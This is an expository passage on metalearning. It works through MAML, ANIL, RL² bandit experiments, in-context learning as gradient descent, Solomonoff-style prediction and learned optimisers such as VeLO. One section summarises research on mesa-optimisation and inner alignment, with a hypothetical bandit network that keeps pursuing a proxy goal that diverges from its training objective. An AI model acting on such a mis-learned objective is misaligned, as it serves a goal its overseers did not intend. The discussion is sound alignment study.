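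Language models differ in how closely they resemble hypernetworks. *NeuroGen* (2025) trains language models on saved network weights so that they can generate new ones from a description of the data, task and architecture. These models are much closer to hypernetworks than Astra is, because they have learned to map a conditioning input to weights. Astra's general training was not meant to teach it this mapping, and it arrives at an edit by trying changes and measuring the results.

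It therefore makes sense to treat weight-space programming as a separate method from hypernetworks. A hypernetwork is slow to train and then very quick to use, while a language model can start editing without special training but has to search again for every new fault. Its most successful search took most of a day.

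## What metalearning is, and how a starting point can be learned

Because Astra's own weights never changed, practice on one network did not make it better at editing the next. Metalearning aims for this kind of improvement. It uses many tasks to search for a procedure that will learn the next task well, usually from little data, whereas ordinary training searches for weights that solve one task.

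*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, warns that researchers have used the word inconsistently. Its own definition has two nested loops. The inner loop learns a single task. The outer loop changes something about how the inner loop learns, written here as ω (omega), so that the inner loop's results improve:

ω* = argmin_ω E_T [ L_T^test( θ_T(ω) ) ].

T is a task drawn from the task distribution. θ_T(ω) is the set of weights the inner loop reaches on T's training examples when it uses ω, and L_T^test is the loss of those weights on other examples from the same task. E_T averages this loss over tasks, and argmin gives the ω that minimizes the average.

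Held-out examples guard against memorisation in the inner loop, as in ordinary training. The outer loop can also overfit, by finding an ω that suits only the training tasks, so researchers set aside whole tasks as well. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), each task is to tell a few kinds of animal apart using very few labelled pictures, and the final test uses combinations of animals that were not among the training tasks.

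ω can be any of several parts of a learner, such as the inner loop's starting weights, the update rule or the architecture. *Beyond backpropagation* (2022) mentions two more options, a feature extractor that all tasks share and a penalty that keeps each task's weights near a learned centre. ω can also be all the weights of a network, which stay fixed while the network learns a task in its activations, the numbers that pass through it.

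Metalearning is older than the methods now in use. In 1987, Schmidhuber, who later built the fast-weight networks, described a system that evolved its own learning rule with a genetic algorithm. Genetic algorithms improve candidates by mutation, recombination and selection.

### Tuning, pretraining and multitask training

Hyperparameter tuning has the same nested form. Someone who tries several learning rates and keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss is running an outer loop by hand. According to *Beyond backpropagation*, tuning uses one task, whereas metalearning averages over many. A metalearned learning rate should therefore work on new datasets, which a tuned one doesn't have to do.

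Multitask training also uses many tasks, but it has no inner loop. It searches for a single θ that does well on all of them without being adapted to each one, which fails when the tasks contradict each other. If "cat" is the first of five possible answers in one task and the fourth in another, no fixed network can classify cats correctly in both.

Transfer learning adapts a network to a new task by training it first on a large dataset (pretraining) and then briefly on the new task (fine-tuning). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) regards this as metalearning with one task. That seems to stretch the term, because pretraining normally minimises the loss before fine-tuning, while metalearning a starting point minimises the loss after it.

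### Learning a starting point

The best-known method for finding such a starting point is MAML, introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any network that gradient descent can train. In MAML, ω is θ, the initial weights. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, which people designed, so MAML automates less of the learner than the general definition allows.

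Take a network with one weight and an inner loop of one step. For task T, the step gives

θ_T = θ − α L_T′(θ),

where α is the inner learning rate and L_T′ is the slope of the task's loss. The outer loop minimises the total loss after this step,

J(θ) = Σ L_T(θ_T).

To lower J by gradient descent, we need to know how it changes with θ. The starting point affects the loss only through θ_T, so the chain rule gives

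J′(θ) = Σ L_T′(θ_T) · (1 − α L_T″(θ)).

The first factor is the slope at the adapted weight. The second measures how far the adapted weight moves when the starting point moves. It contains the second derivative L_T″, the curvature of the loss, because we are differentiating an inner step that already uses the slope. The outer step is θ → θ − β J′(θ), with its own learning rate β. In practice, L_T′(θ) comes from a task's training examples and the outer loss from its held-out ones.

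Suppose there are two tasks, with losses ½θ² and (3/2)(θ − 4)², and α = 0.25. The best weight is 0 for the first task and 4 for the second. Joint training minimises the sum of the losses, whose gradient, θ + 3(θ − 4), is zero at θ = 3. This is closer to the second task's solution because that task's loss is steeper.

One inner step changes the picture. On the first task it turns θ into 0.75θ, covering a quarter of the distance to the solution. On the second it covers three quarters, because a steeper loss produces a larger step. The losses after adaptation are therefore

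½(0.75θ)² and (3/2)(0.25(θ − 4))²,

and their sum is smallest at θ = 1. The steep task can recover from a bad start in one step, so the starting point should favour the task that adapts slowly.

Computing second derivatives takes extra work, so Finn and colleagues also tried a shortcut that leaves out the factor 1 − αL_T″. This first-order version measures each slope at the adapted weight but treats it as the gradient for the starting point. At θ = 2, the adapted weights are 1.5 and 3.5, with slopes of 1.5 and −1.5. These slopes add to zero, so the shortcut leaves θ at 2. The true gradient is 1.5 × 0.75 − 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.75, so full MAML would keep lowering θ to 1.

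| Method | Starting point | Summed loss before adapting | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.625 |
| First-order MAML | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| MAML | 1 | 14 | 1.125 |

MAML's starting point is by far the worst of the three if the network has to work without adaptation.

In a real network, the factor becomes a matrix, I − αH. The Hessian, H, holds a second derivative for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would have a trillion of them. Software doesn't have to compute the full matrix, because one extra backward pass gives the Hessian's product with the gradient. Finn and colleagues found that leaving out this pass made the network computation about 33% faster and hardly changed the accuracy. They suggest that their networks, built from functions like max(0, x), are almost linear over short distances, so most second derivatives are close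 to zero.

### When the inner loop is worth the trouble

The example works because the two tasks adapt at different speeds. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, analysed this case for linear models. Joint training gives an average of the tasks' best weights, in which each task counts in proportion to its curvature c. With enough data for the inner step, MAML counts each task in proportion to

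c(1 − αc)².

In the example, joint training weights the tasks 1 to 3, while MAML weights them 0.5625 to 0.1875, or 3 to 1. If all tasks had the same curvature, the two methods would choose the same starting point and the inner loop would be unnecessary.

Different speeds are not enough, however. The slow tasks also need to have similar solutions, since otherwise no single starting point can be close to them all, and these solutions need to be far from those of the fast tasks. Collins and colleagues measure the excess loss, the amount by which the loss after adaptation exceeds the best possible for each task. Under their assumptions, joint training's excess loss is about

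1 + R²/r

times MAML's, where R is the distance between the centres of the two groups of solutions and r is the spread of the slow tasks' solutions. If R² is twice r, the excess is about three times as large. Collins and colleagues also found support for this pattern in small neural networks, but the formula itself is for linear ones.

### The first results

In Finn and colleagues' first problem, each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to reproduce the wave from a few points on it. Joint training is bound to do badly here, because a network trained on all the waves together can learn only their average, which fits any single wave poorly. When they fine-tuned that network on five points, it overfitted. The MAML network recovered the wave, and it could fill in the right half of the curve from points on the left. It also kept improving with further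 gradient steps, although it had been trained for only one.

The standard test for such methods is few-shot image classification, in which a network has to learn new classes from one or five pictures of each. MiniImageNet, a common benchmark, has 100 classes of small photographs from ImageNet. Some of the classes supply the training tasks, and the test tasks come from classes that the network has never seen. With five classes per task, guessing would score 20%. Finn and colleagues reported these accuracies:

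| Method | One picture per class | Five pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| Matching networks (learned comparison) | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Learned update rule and starting point | 43.4% | 60.6% |
| MAML, first-order | 48.1% | 63.2% |
| MAML | 48.7% | 63.1% |

MAML also worked for reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot and a simulated cheetah had to run forwards in some tasks and backwards in others. With MAML, they adapted within two or three gradient steps. Conventional pretraining was sometimes worse than random starting weights.

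### Fast learning or good features

These results have two possible explanations. MAML may find starting weights that let the whole network adapt quickly to a new task. Or it may find features, such as detectors for fur or wheels, that are already good enough for new tasks, so almost nothing has to change. The difference matters for Clune's argument, which depends on machines finding better ways of learning. Good features help with new tasks that resemble the old ones, but a better learning procedure should also help with tasks that don't.

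Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) by freezing layers. They trained a network with MAML, then let the inner loop change only the last layer on the test tasks. The last layer has to change because the order of the answers differs from task to task. Accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% with one picture per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. The layers' outputs before and after adaptation showed the same pattern, with similarities above 0.9 for the earlier layers (1 means identical) and below 0.5 for the last.

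They then removed the inner loop for the earlier layers during training as well. This version, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), scored 46.7% and 61.5%, and each training step was 1.7 times as fast. Finally, they removed the last layer at test time and gave each new picture the label of the examples whose features were most similar. This method needs no gradient steps on the new task and scored 48.0% and 62.2%. On this benchmark, the inner loop contributed almost nothing once training was over.

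Practising on small tasks during training produced better features, even though the network barely used its ability to adapt. Raghu and colleagues compared features from different kinds of training, using the same similarity test with one picture per class. MAML's features scored 48.4%, compared with 39.7% for features from ordinary classification of all the training classes and 32.9% for random features. Multitask training without a task-specific last layer scored only 26.5%.

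MiniImageNet may also be too easy a test of adaptation, because its test classes come from the same collection of photographs as its training classes. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites results from BOIL, which freezes the last layer and adapts the earlier ones, the opposite of ANIL. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL on test tasks from a different dataset. Changing the features seems to help when the old ones no longer fit, and MAML may rely too heavily on reusing them.

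### Plain pretraining catches up

If performance depends mostly on good features, there may be simpler ways to learn them. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained a network on one ordinary classification problem that included all the training classes. For each new task, they froze the network and fitted only a linear classifier to its features. On MiniImageNet, this reached 62.0% accuracy with one picture per class and 79.6% with five. MetaOptNet, the strongest metalearning method with the same type of network, reached 62.6% and 78.6%. Training a second network to imitate the first raised Tian and Wang's scores to 64.8% and 82.1%.

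Their comparison with MAML is less informative, because the MAML score of 48.7% came from a small network with four convolutional layers, while Tian and colleagues used a much larger one with twelve. Network size, the training recipe and the fitted classifier could all help explain why ordinary classification did so much better here than in Raghu and colleagues' test.

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, compared pretraining with MAML, using the same architecture and optimiser for both and training each until it stopped improving. Across 21 benchmarks, pretraining did better on average when a benchmark's tasks were similar to one another, and MAML did better when they were diverse. Both average differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, which statisticians consider small. Results on individual benchmarks varied much more,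 with pretraining ahead by more than a standard deviation on one set of flower pictures and first-order MAML ahead by up to about one on one of aircraft. When they trained GPT-2 on web text with each method, they found no significant difference.

MAML is also difficult to use with deep networks. Babu, Savarese and Maire, in *HyperNetwork Designs for Improved Classification and Robust Meta-Learning*, report that a deep network trained with MAML from random weights performs close to chance, and that the standard practice is to pretrain the network first. MAML then refines the starting point that pretraining produced.

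By 2026 most starting points came from pretraining. The adapters in the earlier sections all start from a language model that was trained to predict text, with no inner loop in the loss. Hoppmann and Scholz treat MAML as an early landmark and devote most of their history to learners that adapt through memory. They still list uses for metalearning in robotics, medicine and control systems, where each new robot or patient supplies little data. They also note that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers once had to build in with special training schemes. Without precise definitions, they add, it is hard to tell whether such a model is metalearning.

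### A hypernetwork in place of the inner loop

An inner loop starts with a task's examples and ends with weights for that task. A hypernetwork can do the same if its conditioning input is the set of examples, D_T:

θ_T = g_φ(D_T).

If the outer loop trains φ to lower the loss on held-out examples, the hypernetwork fits the definition of metalearning, with ω = φ. It replaces the steps of gradient descent with one forward pass. The hypernetwork for ARC-1D puzzles worked this way.

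The forward pass is much faster, as the comparison of Doc-to-LoRA with context distillation showed. It also doesn't need a loss for the new task, so the conditioning input can be a document or a description without correct answers. Training is also simpler in one respect, because full MAML has to send gradients back through every inner step and keep the intermediate results in memory. This is why MAML's inner loops are short. Raghu and colleagues, for example, used five steps in training.

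A hypernetwork also doesn't need a common starting point for all tasks. In the two-task example, MAML cannot get the summed loss below 1.125, because one step from a shared starting point cannot reach both 0 and 4. A hypernetwork that can distinguish the tasks could output 0 for one and 4 for the other, reducing the loss to zero.

Suppose there is a third task, with loss ½(θ + 8)². From θ = 1, each inner step covers a quarter of the remaining distance to −8, so ten steps reach about −7.5. The outer loop did not prepare the learner for this task, but gradient descent still measures the error and keeps reducing it. The hypernetwork has only learned to output 0 or 4, and if its output for the new task is wrong, nothing in its single forward pass corrects it. The published Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork failed in this way on Wen and colleagues' household tasks. An inner loop can also use a thousand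 examples when training prepared it for five, while a hypernetwork may handle the larger set badly. MAML also adds no parameters to the network, whereas a hypernetwork needs many of its own.

Few-shot benchmarks are a weak test of which approach learns better, because task-specific learning of any kind barely raises scores on them. Raghu and colleagues compared published methods that classify new pictures in a single pass. In one method, letting the whole set of examples influence how the network represented each picture raised accuracy on MiniImageNet from 41.2% to 44.2%. In a later set of tests, methods with and without such an influence differed by about one point.

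The two approaches also combine well, since a hypernetwork can supply the first guess and gradient descent can correct it. Babu and colleagues put a hypernetwork inside MAML. The inner loop adjusts the labels from which the hypernetwork generates each layer, and the outer loop trains the hypernetwork. The labels usually have as many numbers as the layer they produce, which gives the inner loop plenty to adapt. The combination performed better than an ordinary network when the test tasks came from a different dataset. Babu and colleagues also describe LEO, an earlier method by Rusu and colleagues, in which one network compresses a task's examples into a short code and another turns the code into weights. The inner loop then improves the code by gradient descent, so it adjusts only a few numbers instead of all the weights. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, LEO scored 61.8% on MiniImageNet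 with one picture per class, about the same as plain pretraining with a smaller network.

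## Networks that learn without changing their weights

A network with a memory can learn a new task without gradient steps or a hypernetwork to supply new weights. Its memory is the activations it carries from one step to the next, which change with experience while the weights stay fixed. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks to learn this way in *RL²*. The name refers to the method's two levels of reinforcement learning: a slow algorithm trains the weights, and a fast one then runs in the activations. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) developed much the same method at DeepMind in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

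### Two slot machines

Both teams used bandit problems, in which a player faces a row of slot machines, or arms. Each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Wang and colleagues used two arms, drew each probability at random between 0 and 1, and allowed 100 pulls per game.

Suppose arm A has paid out on two of three pulls and arm B is untried. If every payout probability was equally likely at the start, the best estimate for an arm after s wins and f losses is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which gives 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Trying B once therefore costs 0.1 of a payout on average. If B pays, which has a probability of ½, its estimate rises to 2/3 and the player can stay with it. If it doesn't, the player goes back to A. Later pulls pay ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.633 on average, instead of 0.6. The gain covers the cost after three more pulls, so B is worth trying early in the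 game but not at the end.

Nobody programmed this reasoning into the network, which is an LSTM with 48 hidden units. At each pull, it receives its last action, the resulting payout and the number of the pull. It uses these to update its memory and outputs a probability for each arm. The memory is reset before each game and the weights are the same in every game, so only the memory can record which arm has done better in the current game.

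The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a game, so an early pull of an untried arm gets credit for the later payouts it makes possible. Training therefore favours weights that make the network explore first and then settle on the better arm.

After 20,000 training games, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights and tested it on new games. It did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, but not as well as the Gittins index, which is close to optimal on this problem. When they removed the payout from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance, so the network had been learning from payouts during each game.

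Duan and colleagues used more arms, and their network had mixed success in longer games. These are average total payouts:

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

To find out why RL² fell behind in the hardest setting, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it then played as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better learning method than the one the outer loop had found.

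### A learner fitted to its tasks

A learned method can exploit regularities in its training tasks. Wang and colleagues linked the two arms by making their probabilities always add up to one, so pulling either arm gave information about both. Networks trained on linked arms used this and did about as well as the Gittins index. But they did worse than before on independent arms, and networks trained on independent arms did worse on linked ones.

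Another game had eleven arms and allowed only five pulls. One arm paid 5 and nine paid 1. The eleventh paid less than any of these on average, but the amount identified the arm that paid 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, despite its lower payout, and then pulled the arm that paid 5. In a third experiment, the probabilities changed quickly in some games and slowly in others, and the network relied more on recent payouts when the probabilities changed quickly. In effect, it had learned a rule for setting its own learning rate, a component that people usually design.

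What the network learns in a game disappears when its memory is reset, so this method doesn't provide long-term memory either.

### Whether next-word training is metalearning

Language models also improve at a task when the prompt contains examples of it, which is called in-context learning. Their developers trained them to predict text, without assembling a collection of tasks as Duan and Wang did.

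Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, summarise the argument that such training can still be metalearning. Suppose each training sequence comes from some task ν (nu), and that tasks differ in how often they occur. A model with the lowest possible prediction loss must then predict according to

ξ(next | past) = Σ w_ν(past) ν(next | past),

where ν(next | past) is the correct prediction for task ν and w_ν(past) is the probability that the sequence comes from ν, given what has appeared so far. This is Bayesian inference.

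For example, suppose half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. Before the first toss, the ideal model gives heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the probability that the sequence comes from the first coin is 0.9, so the model gives heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on the next toss. After two heads it gives 0.89, so its predictions have improved without any change to its weights.

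Ordinary text fits the two-loop definition of metalearning if we treat each document as a task. The earlier words are the training examples, the later words are the held-out ones, and the outer loop adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss on the later words. But on this reading, any model that uses context is a metalearner. The coin model also learns very little, since it only has to recognise which of two familiar coins it has been given. A harder question is whether a model can learn a task unlike those in its training data, and if so, how.

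### A gradient step inside an attention layer

One proposed mechanism is gradient descent carried out by attention. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave a simple construction for it. Take a linear model y = Wx and N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), with the loss

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

One gradient step with learning rate η (eta) changes W by

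ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, this is (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ, and the prediction for a new input x becomes

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

Attention without the softmax, as in the linear transformers described earlier, outputs Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q). If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example answers and the query is the new input, the two expressions are the same except for the constant η/N, which a final matrix can supply. The layer therefore computes the prediction a linear model would make after one gradient step, without storing that model's weights.

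Suppose the prompt gives 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and asks about 3, with η = 0.2. Each layer performs one step of gradient descent. In the first layer, the sum of yᵢxᵢ is 2 + 8 = 10, so ΔW = 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the prediction is 3. The layer also subtracts its new predictions from the example answers, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same operation to those errors and adds 0.1 × (1 + 4) = 0.5 to W. This raises the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

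This proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new random regression problems and compared it with the construction. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. Both also became less accurate together on inputs larger than those in training. After a correction for scale, the average of the trained and constructed weights worked equally well. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a related proof that the best possible weights for such a layer perform one gradient step, with the gradient rescaled by a matrix.

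Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for the curvature of the loss. The match was less close with softmax attention, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of what happens in large models.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that these results are weak evidence about real language models. The small transformers trained only on lists of inputs and answers from one family of problems, while language models train on ordinary text. In the construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices are zero, but the matrices of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, are far less sparse. The constant η/N also has to change with the number of examples in the prompt.

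The point about sparsity is weaker than it looks. As von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and two matrices with no zero entries can have a product that is mostly zeros.

The effect of example order is better evidence about whether language models learn from a prompt by gradient descent. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers can depend heavily on the order of the examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues put eight labelled news items in ten different orders and found that LLaMA-7B's sensitivity to order differed from that of fine-tuning, even with Adam. Learning from the prompt and fine-tuning also changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. These results rule out an exact equivalence between the two for that model, but its attention layers could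 still do something similar to gradient descent alongside other operations.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, extend the idea to prompts that list earlier answers with their scores. They show that attention can give high-scoring answers more influence, much as a basic reinforcement learning algorithm does. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions, and the question remains open.

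### From memorising to learning

Even if the mechanism in large models is uncertain, researchers can measure when a general learner appears. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made many tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels by a random matrix and shuffled the labels, so a 3 might be labelled 7. A transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

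With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them all, and extra examples in the prompt made no difference. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it faced, but it failed on new ones. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it began to improve from examples on new tasks, including tasks made from other image datasets. These are its accuracies after 99 examples, when trained only on MNIST tasks. Guessing would score 10%.

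| Method | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| LSTM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Transformer | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| VSML | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% |

VSML, an earlier learned method, has extra structure that people designed to make it treat all inputs alike. The transformer performed nearly as well without that structure, and did better than gradient descent. Kirsch and colleagues attribute the LSTM's poor results to its small memory. They found that memory size matters more for this kind of learning than the number of weights.

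It is not clear how sophisticated the learned method is. Giving each new image the label of the most similar example would work to some extent on all these tasks, and accuracy scores alone can't show that the transformer does more than that. The scores on photographs are also low. But the change from memorising to learning came from adding tasks, not from a new architecture or update rule. *Learning without training* (2025) mentions a similar finding for language models, whose in-context learning seems to depend on the diversity of the training text.

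### Training on random programs

The most diverse set of tasks would include every pattern that a computer can generate. Ray Solomonoff described the ideal predictor for this set in 1964. It weights each program whose output begins with the data so far by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. If the data are 0101, one program of 10 bits might print 01 forever, while another of 14 bits prints 0101 and then only ones. The first has 16 times the weight of the second, so if these were the only candidates, the predictor would assign a probability of 16/17 to the next bit being 0.

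If the shortest program that generates the data is N bits long, this method makes fewer than N mistakes before its predictions become perfect (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, *Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024). No computer can carry it out, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate it by metalearning. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict its output of up to 256 symbols.

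Larger networks predicted better. On a simpler family of random sources, whose optimal predictor is known, the largest transformer matched it. But training on random programs raised the transformers' accuracy only slightly on fifteen other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training, though a universal method should do better with more data. Random programs very rarely produce anything like a chess game or a book, as Grau-Moya and colleagues point out, while human text is full of examples of what people want a model to do.

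Any predictor that runs on a computer also has a limit in principle, because someone can write a program that runs the predictor and always prints whichever bit the predictor rates less likely. The predictor will then get every bit of that sequence wrong. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces this kind of difficulty to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and concludes that no learning method is truly universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument that computable approximations to Solomonoff induction lose all of its optimality properties.

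For a limited family of tasks, an approximation to the ideal predictor can work well on average and still fail badly on some tasks. Li and Teng calculated that if a model's average loss exceeds the ideal by η bits over a whole sequence, its extra prediction error on a task can be of order η/w, where w is the task's share of the training data. If η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, the ideal predictor's total error on that task is at most of order 20, but the approximation can add an error of order 10,000. The average extra error across all tasks, weighted by their shares of the training data, is only of order 0.01.

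Li and Teng's result matters for the hope that metalearning will lead to general intelligence, because unfamiliar problems are by definition rare in the training data. A model could score very well on benchmarks that resemble its training data and still be poor at learning something new. The result also supports generating more training examples for rare but important tasks as a remedy.

### The Adaptive Agent

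*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which uses memory-based metalearning in a far richer setting. The agent acts in XLand 2.0, a simulator that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. Each task combines a world, a game and possibly other players, and the agent receives a reward only while it satisfies the game's goal. "Production rules" govern how objects change when they meet, so the agent may have to experiment to learn how to make the object it needs. Other tasks require using tools or dividing the work with another player.

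The agent can have several attempts at each task. The simulator resets the world after each attempt but keeps the agent's memory, as in RL², so the agent can use one attempt to discover the rules and the next to apply them.

Hoppmann and Scholz single out two techniques that made training at this scale possible. An automated curriculum chooses tasks to suit the agent's current ability, and in distillation a new network first learns to imitate an existing one. DeepMind had already used both in the first version of XLand, introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). In that version, each generation of agents learned from the best agent of the previous generation, and the training process generated new tasks in response to the agents' behaviour.

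The Adaptive Agent shows that learning in activations can work beyond slot machines and scrambled digits. But all its tasks take place in one simulator, with the same controls and the same basic kinds of goal, so its success there is not evidence that it could learn mathematics or a language.

### When the learned learner has another objective

In MAML, a person writes the loss that the inner loop reduces. A network that learns through changes in its activations has no such written loss, so its designers know what they rewarded during training but not what objective the resulting procedure follows.

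In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) call the training algorithm the base optimiser. They call the trained network a mesa-optimiser if it also searches for whatever best meets some objective. The mesa-optimiser's objective may differ from the one used in training, and inner alignment is the problem of making the two agree.

The eleven-armed game can illustrate the problem. In every training game, the arm that the informative arm identifies is also the arm that pays 5. Training therefore can't distinguish a network that aims for the highest payout from one that aims to pull the identified arm. Now imagine a game in which the information is wrong and the identified arm pays only 1. The first network would start looking elsewhere. The second would go on pulling the identified arm, although it had correctly learned which arm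 that was. Its ability to learn would be intact, but it would be using that ability for the wrong end. (Wang and colleagues did not run this test.)

Metalearning and mesa-optimisation are different. MAML is a metalearning method, but it produces starting weights, not necessarily a network that optimises anything. A network trained only on chess might search through possible moves internally, which would make it a mesa-optimiser even if it could never learn another game.

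One objection is that the second network in the example may not have an objective and could simply have learned to pull the identified arm out of habit. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that optimisation can produce a network that doesn't optimise anything, and give image classifiers as an example. To show that a network has an objective, researchers would need evidence of an internal search, such as the network finding a new way to reach the same outcome when the usual way is blocked.

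The term "mesa-optimiser" can also make harmless results sound alarming. Von Oswald and colleagues use it for their trained transformers because they perform gradient descent internally. But the loss the transformers reduce is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, which is very close to the loss they were trained to reduce.

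## Learned update rules

MAML learns where gradient descent starts but keeps gradient descent itself. A learned optimiser does the reverse. It starts from ordinary random weights, and a small neural network decides how each weight changes. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a rule of the form

θ → θ + g(∇, h; φ),

where ∇ is the gradient, h is a memory of earlier gradients and φ stands for the small network's own weights. If g always returned −ε∇, this would be plain gradient descent.

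Their g was an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. A network that read all the gradients at once would be enormous, so they applied the same small LSTM to each weight separately. The copies share φ, but each has its own memory, so the LSTM can take larger steps for a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign than for one whose gradient keeps changing sign. The same φ can be used for networks of any size, and the order of the neurons doesn't affect the updates.

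In the outer loop, the LSTM trains a small network, then Adam adjusts φ using the gradient of that network's losses, summed over the run.

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the LSTM to optimise a digit classifier with 20 hidden neurons over runs of 100 steps. On new runs it reduced the loss faster than Adam and three other standard optimisers, all with tuned learning rates. It still did better when they extended the run to 200 steps, doubled the hidden neurons or added a second hidden layer. But it failed when the neurons computed max(0, x) instead of the smooth function used in training. Some specialisation is unavoidable, because a theorem shows that no method beats random search on average across all the problems in a broad class of optimisation problems. A useful learned optimiser therefore needs to specialise in a range of problems wide enough to include the networks that people want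 to train.

### Short-sighted and unstable training

The length of the practice runs causes trouble in either direction. Suppose the only thing to learn is a learning rate a, and the task is to minimise

J = ½(u² + 0.01v²)

from u = 1 and v = 10. The loss starts at 1, with half of it due to each weight. After N steps of gradient descent it is

½(1 − a)^(2N) + ½(1 − 0.01a)^(2N).

| Learning rate | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 100 steps |
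|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.066 |
| 1.9 | 0.89 | 0.011 |
| 2.1 | 1.08 | 95 million |

An outer loop that minimizes the loss after one step sets the learning rate a to 1.01, which nearly eliminates u's half of the loss but hardly changes v. After 100 steps at this rate, the loss is six times what it would be at a rate of 1.9. An outer loop that minimizes the loss after 100 steps avoids this mistake, but that loss rises steeply just beyond the good values of a. At a = 2.1, its slope is about 17 billion, so a gradient step from there would move a far from the good values. In a real network, backpropagation through a long training run multiplies one matrix per step, and the product can explode in the same way.

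Andrychowicz and colleagues cut their runs into stretches of 20 steps, which kept the gradients manageable but risked making the learned rule short-sighted. Gregor (2020), in *Finding online neural update rules by learning to remember*, avoided long runs by training a rule to remember recent experience.

Evolution strategies, another remedy, don't require backpropagation through the training run. The outer loop adds a small random change to φ and trains once, then subtracts the same change from the original φ and trains again. If raising one number in φ by 0.1 gives a final loss of 3 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 5, the estimated slope is (3 − 5)/0.2 = −10. Averaging over many random changes smooths out the cliffs, but every estimate requires complete training runs.

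### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this on a very large scale. The outer training of a single optimiser took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), with 1,000 to 4,000 chips running for about four weeks.

VeLO contains a hypernetwork. For each weight matrix in the network being trained, an LSTM with 512 units takes in summary information, including the mean and variance of the weights, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. The LSTM generates the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four neurons each, which computes the change to each weight in the matrix. This saves computation because the LSTM runs once per matrix and only the tiny network runs for every weight.

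The training tasks combined random architectures, datasets and loss functions, and some consisted of training other learned optimisers. The outer loop minimised the training loss at the end of each run. VeLO learned to increase its step size at the start and reduce it towards the end, a schedule that people usually set by hand. More unusually, because only the final loss counted, the loss could stay flat or even rise partway through a run and then drop sharply just before the end.

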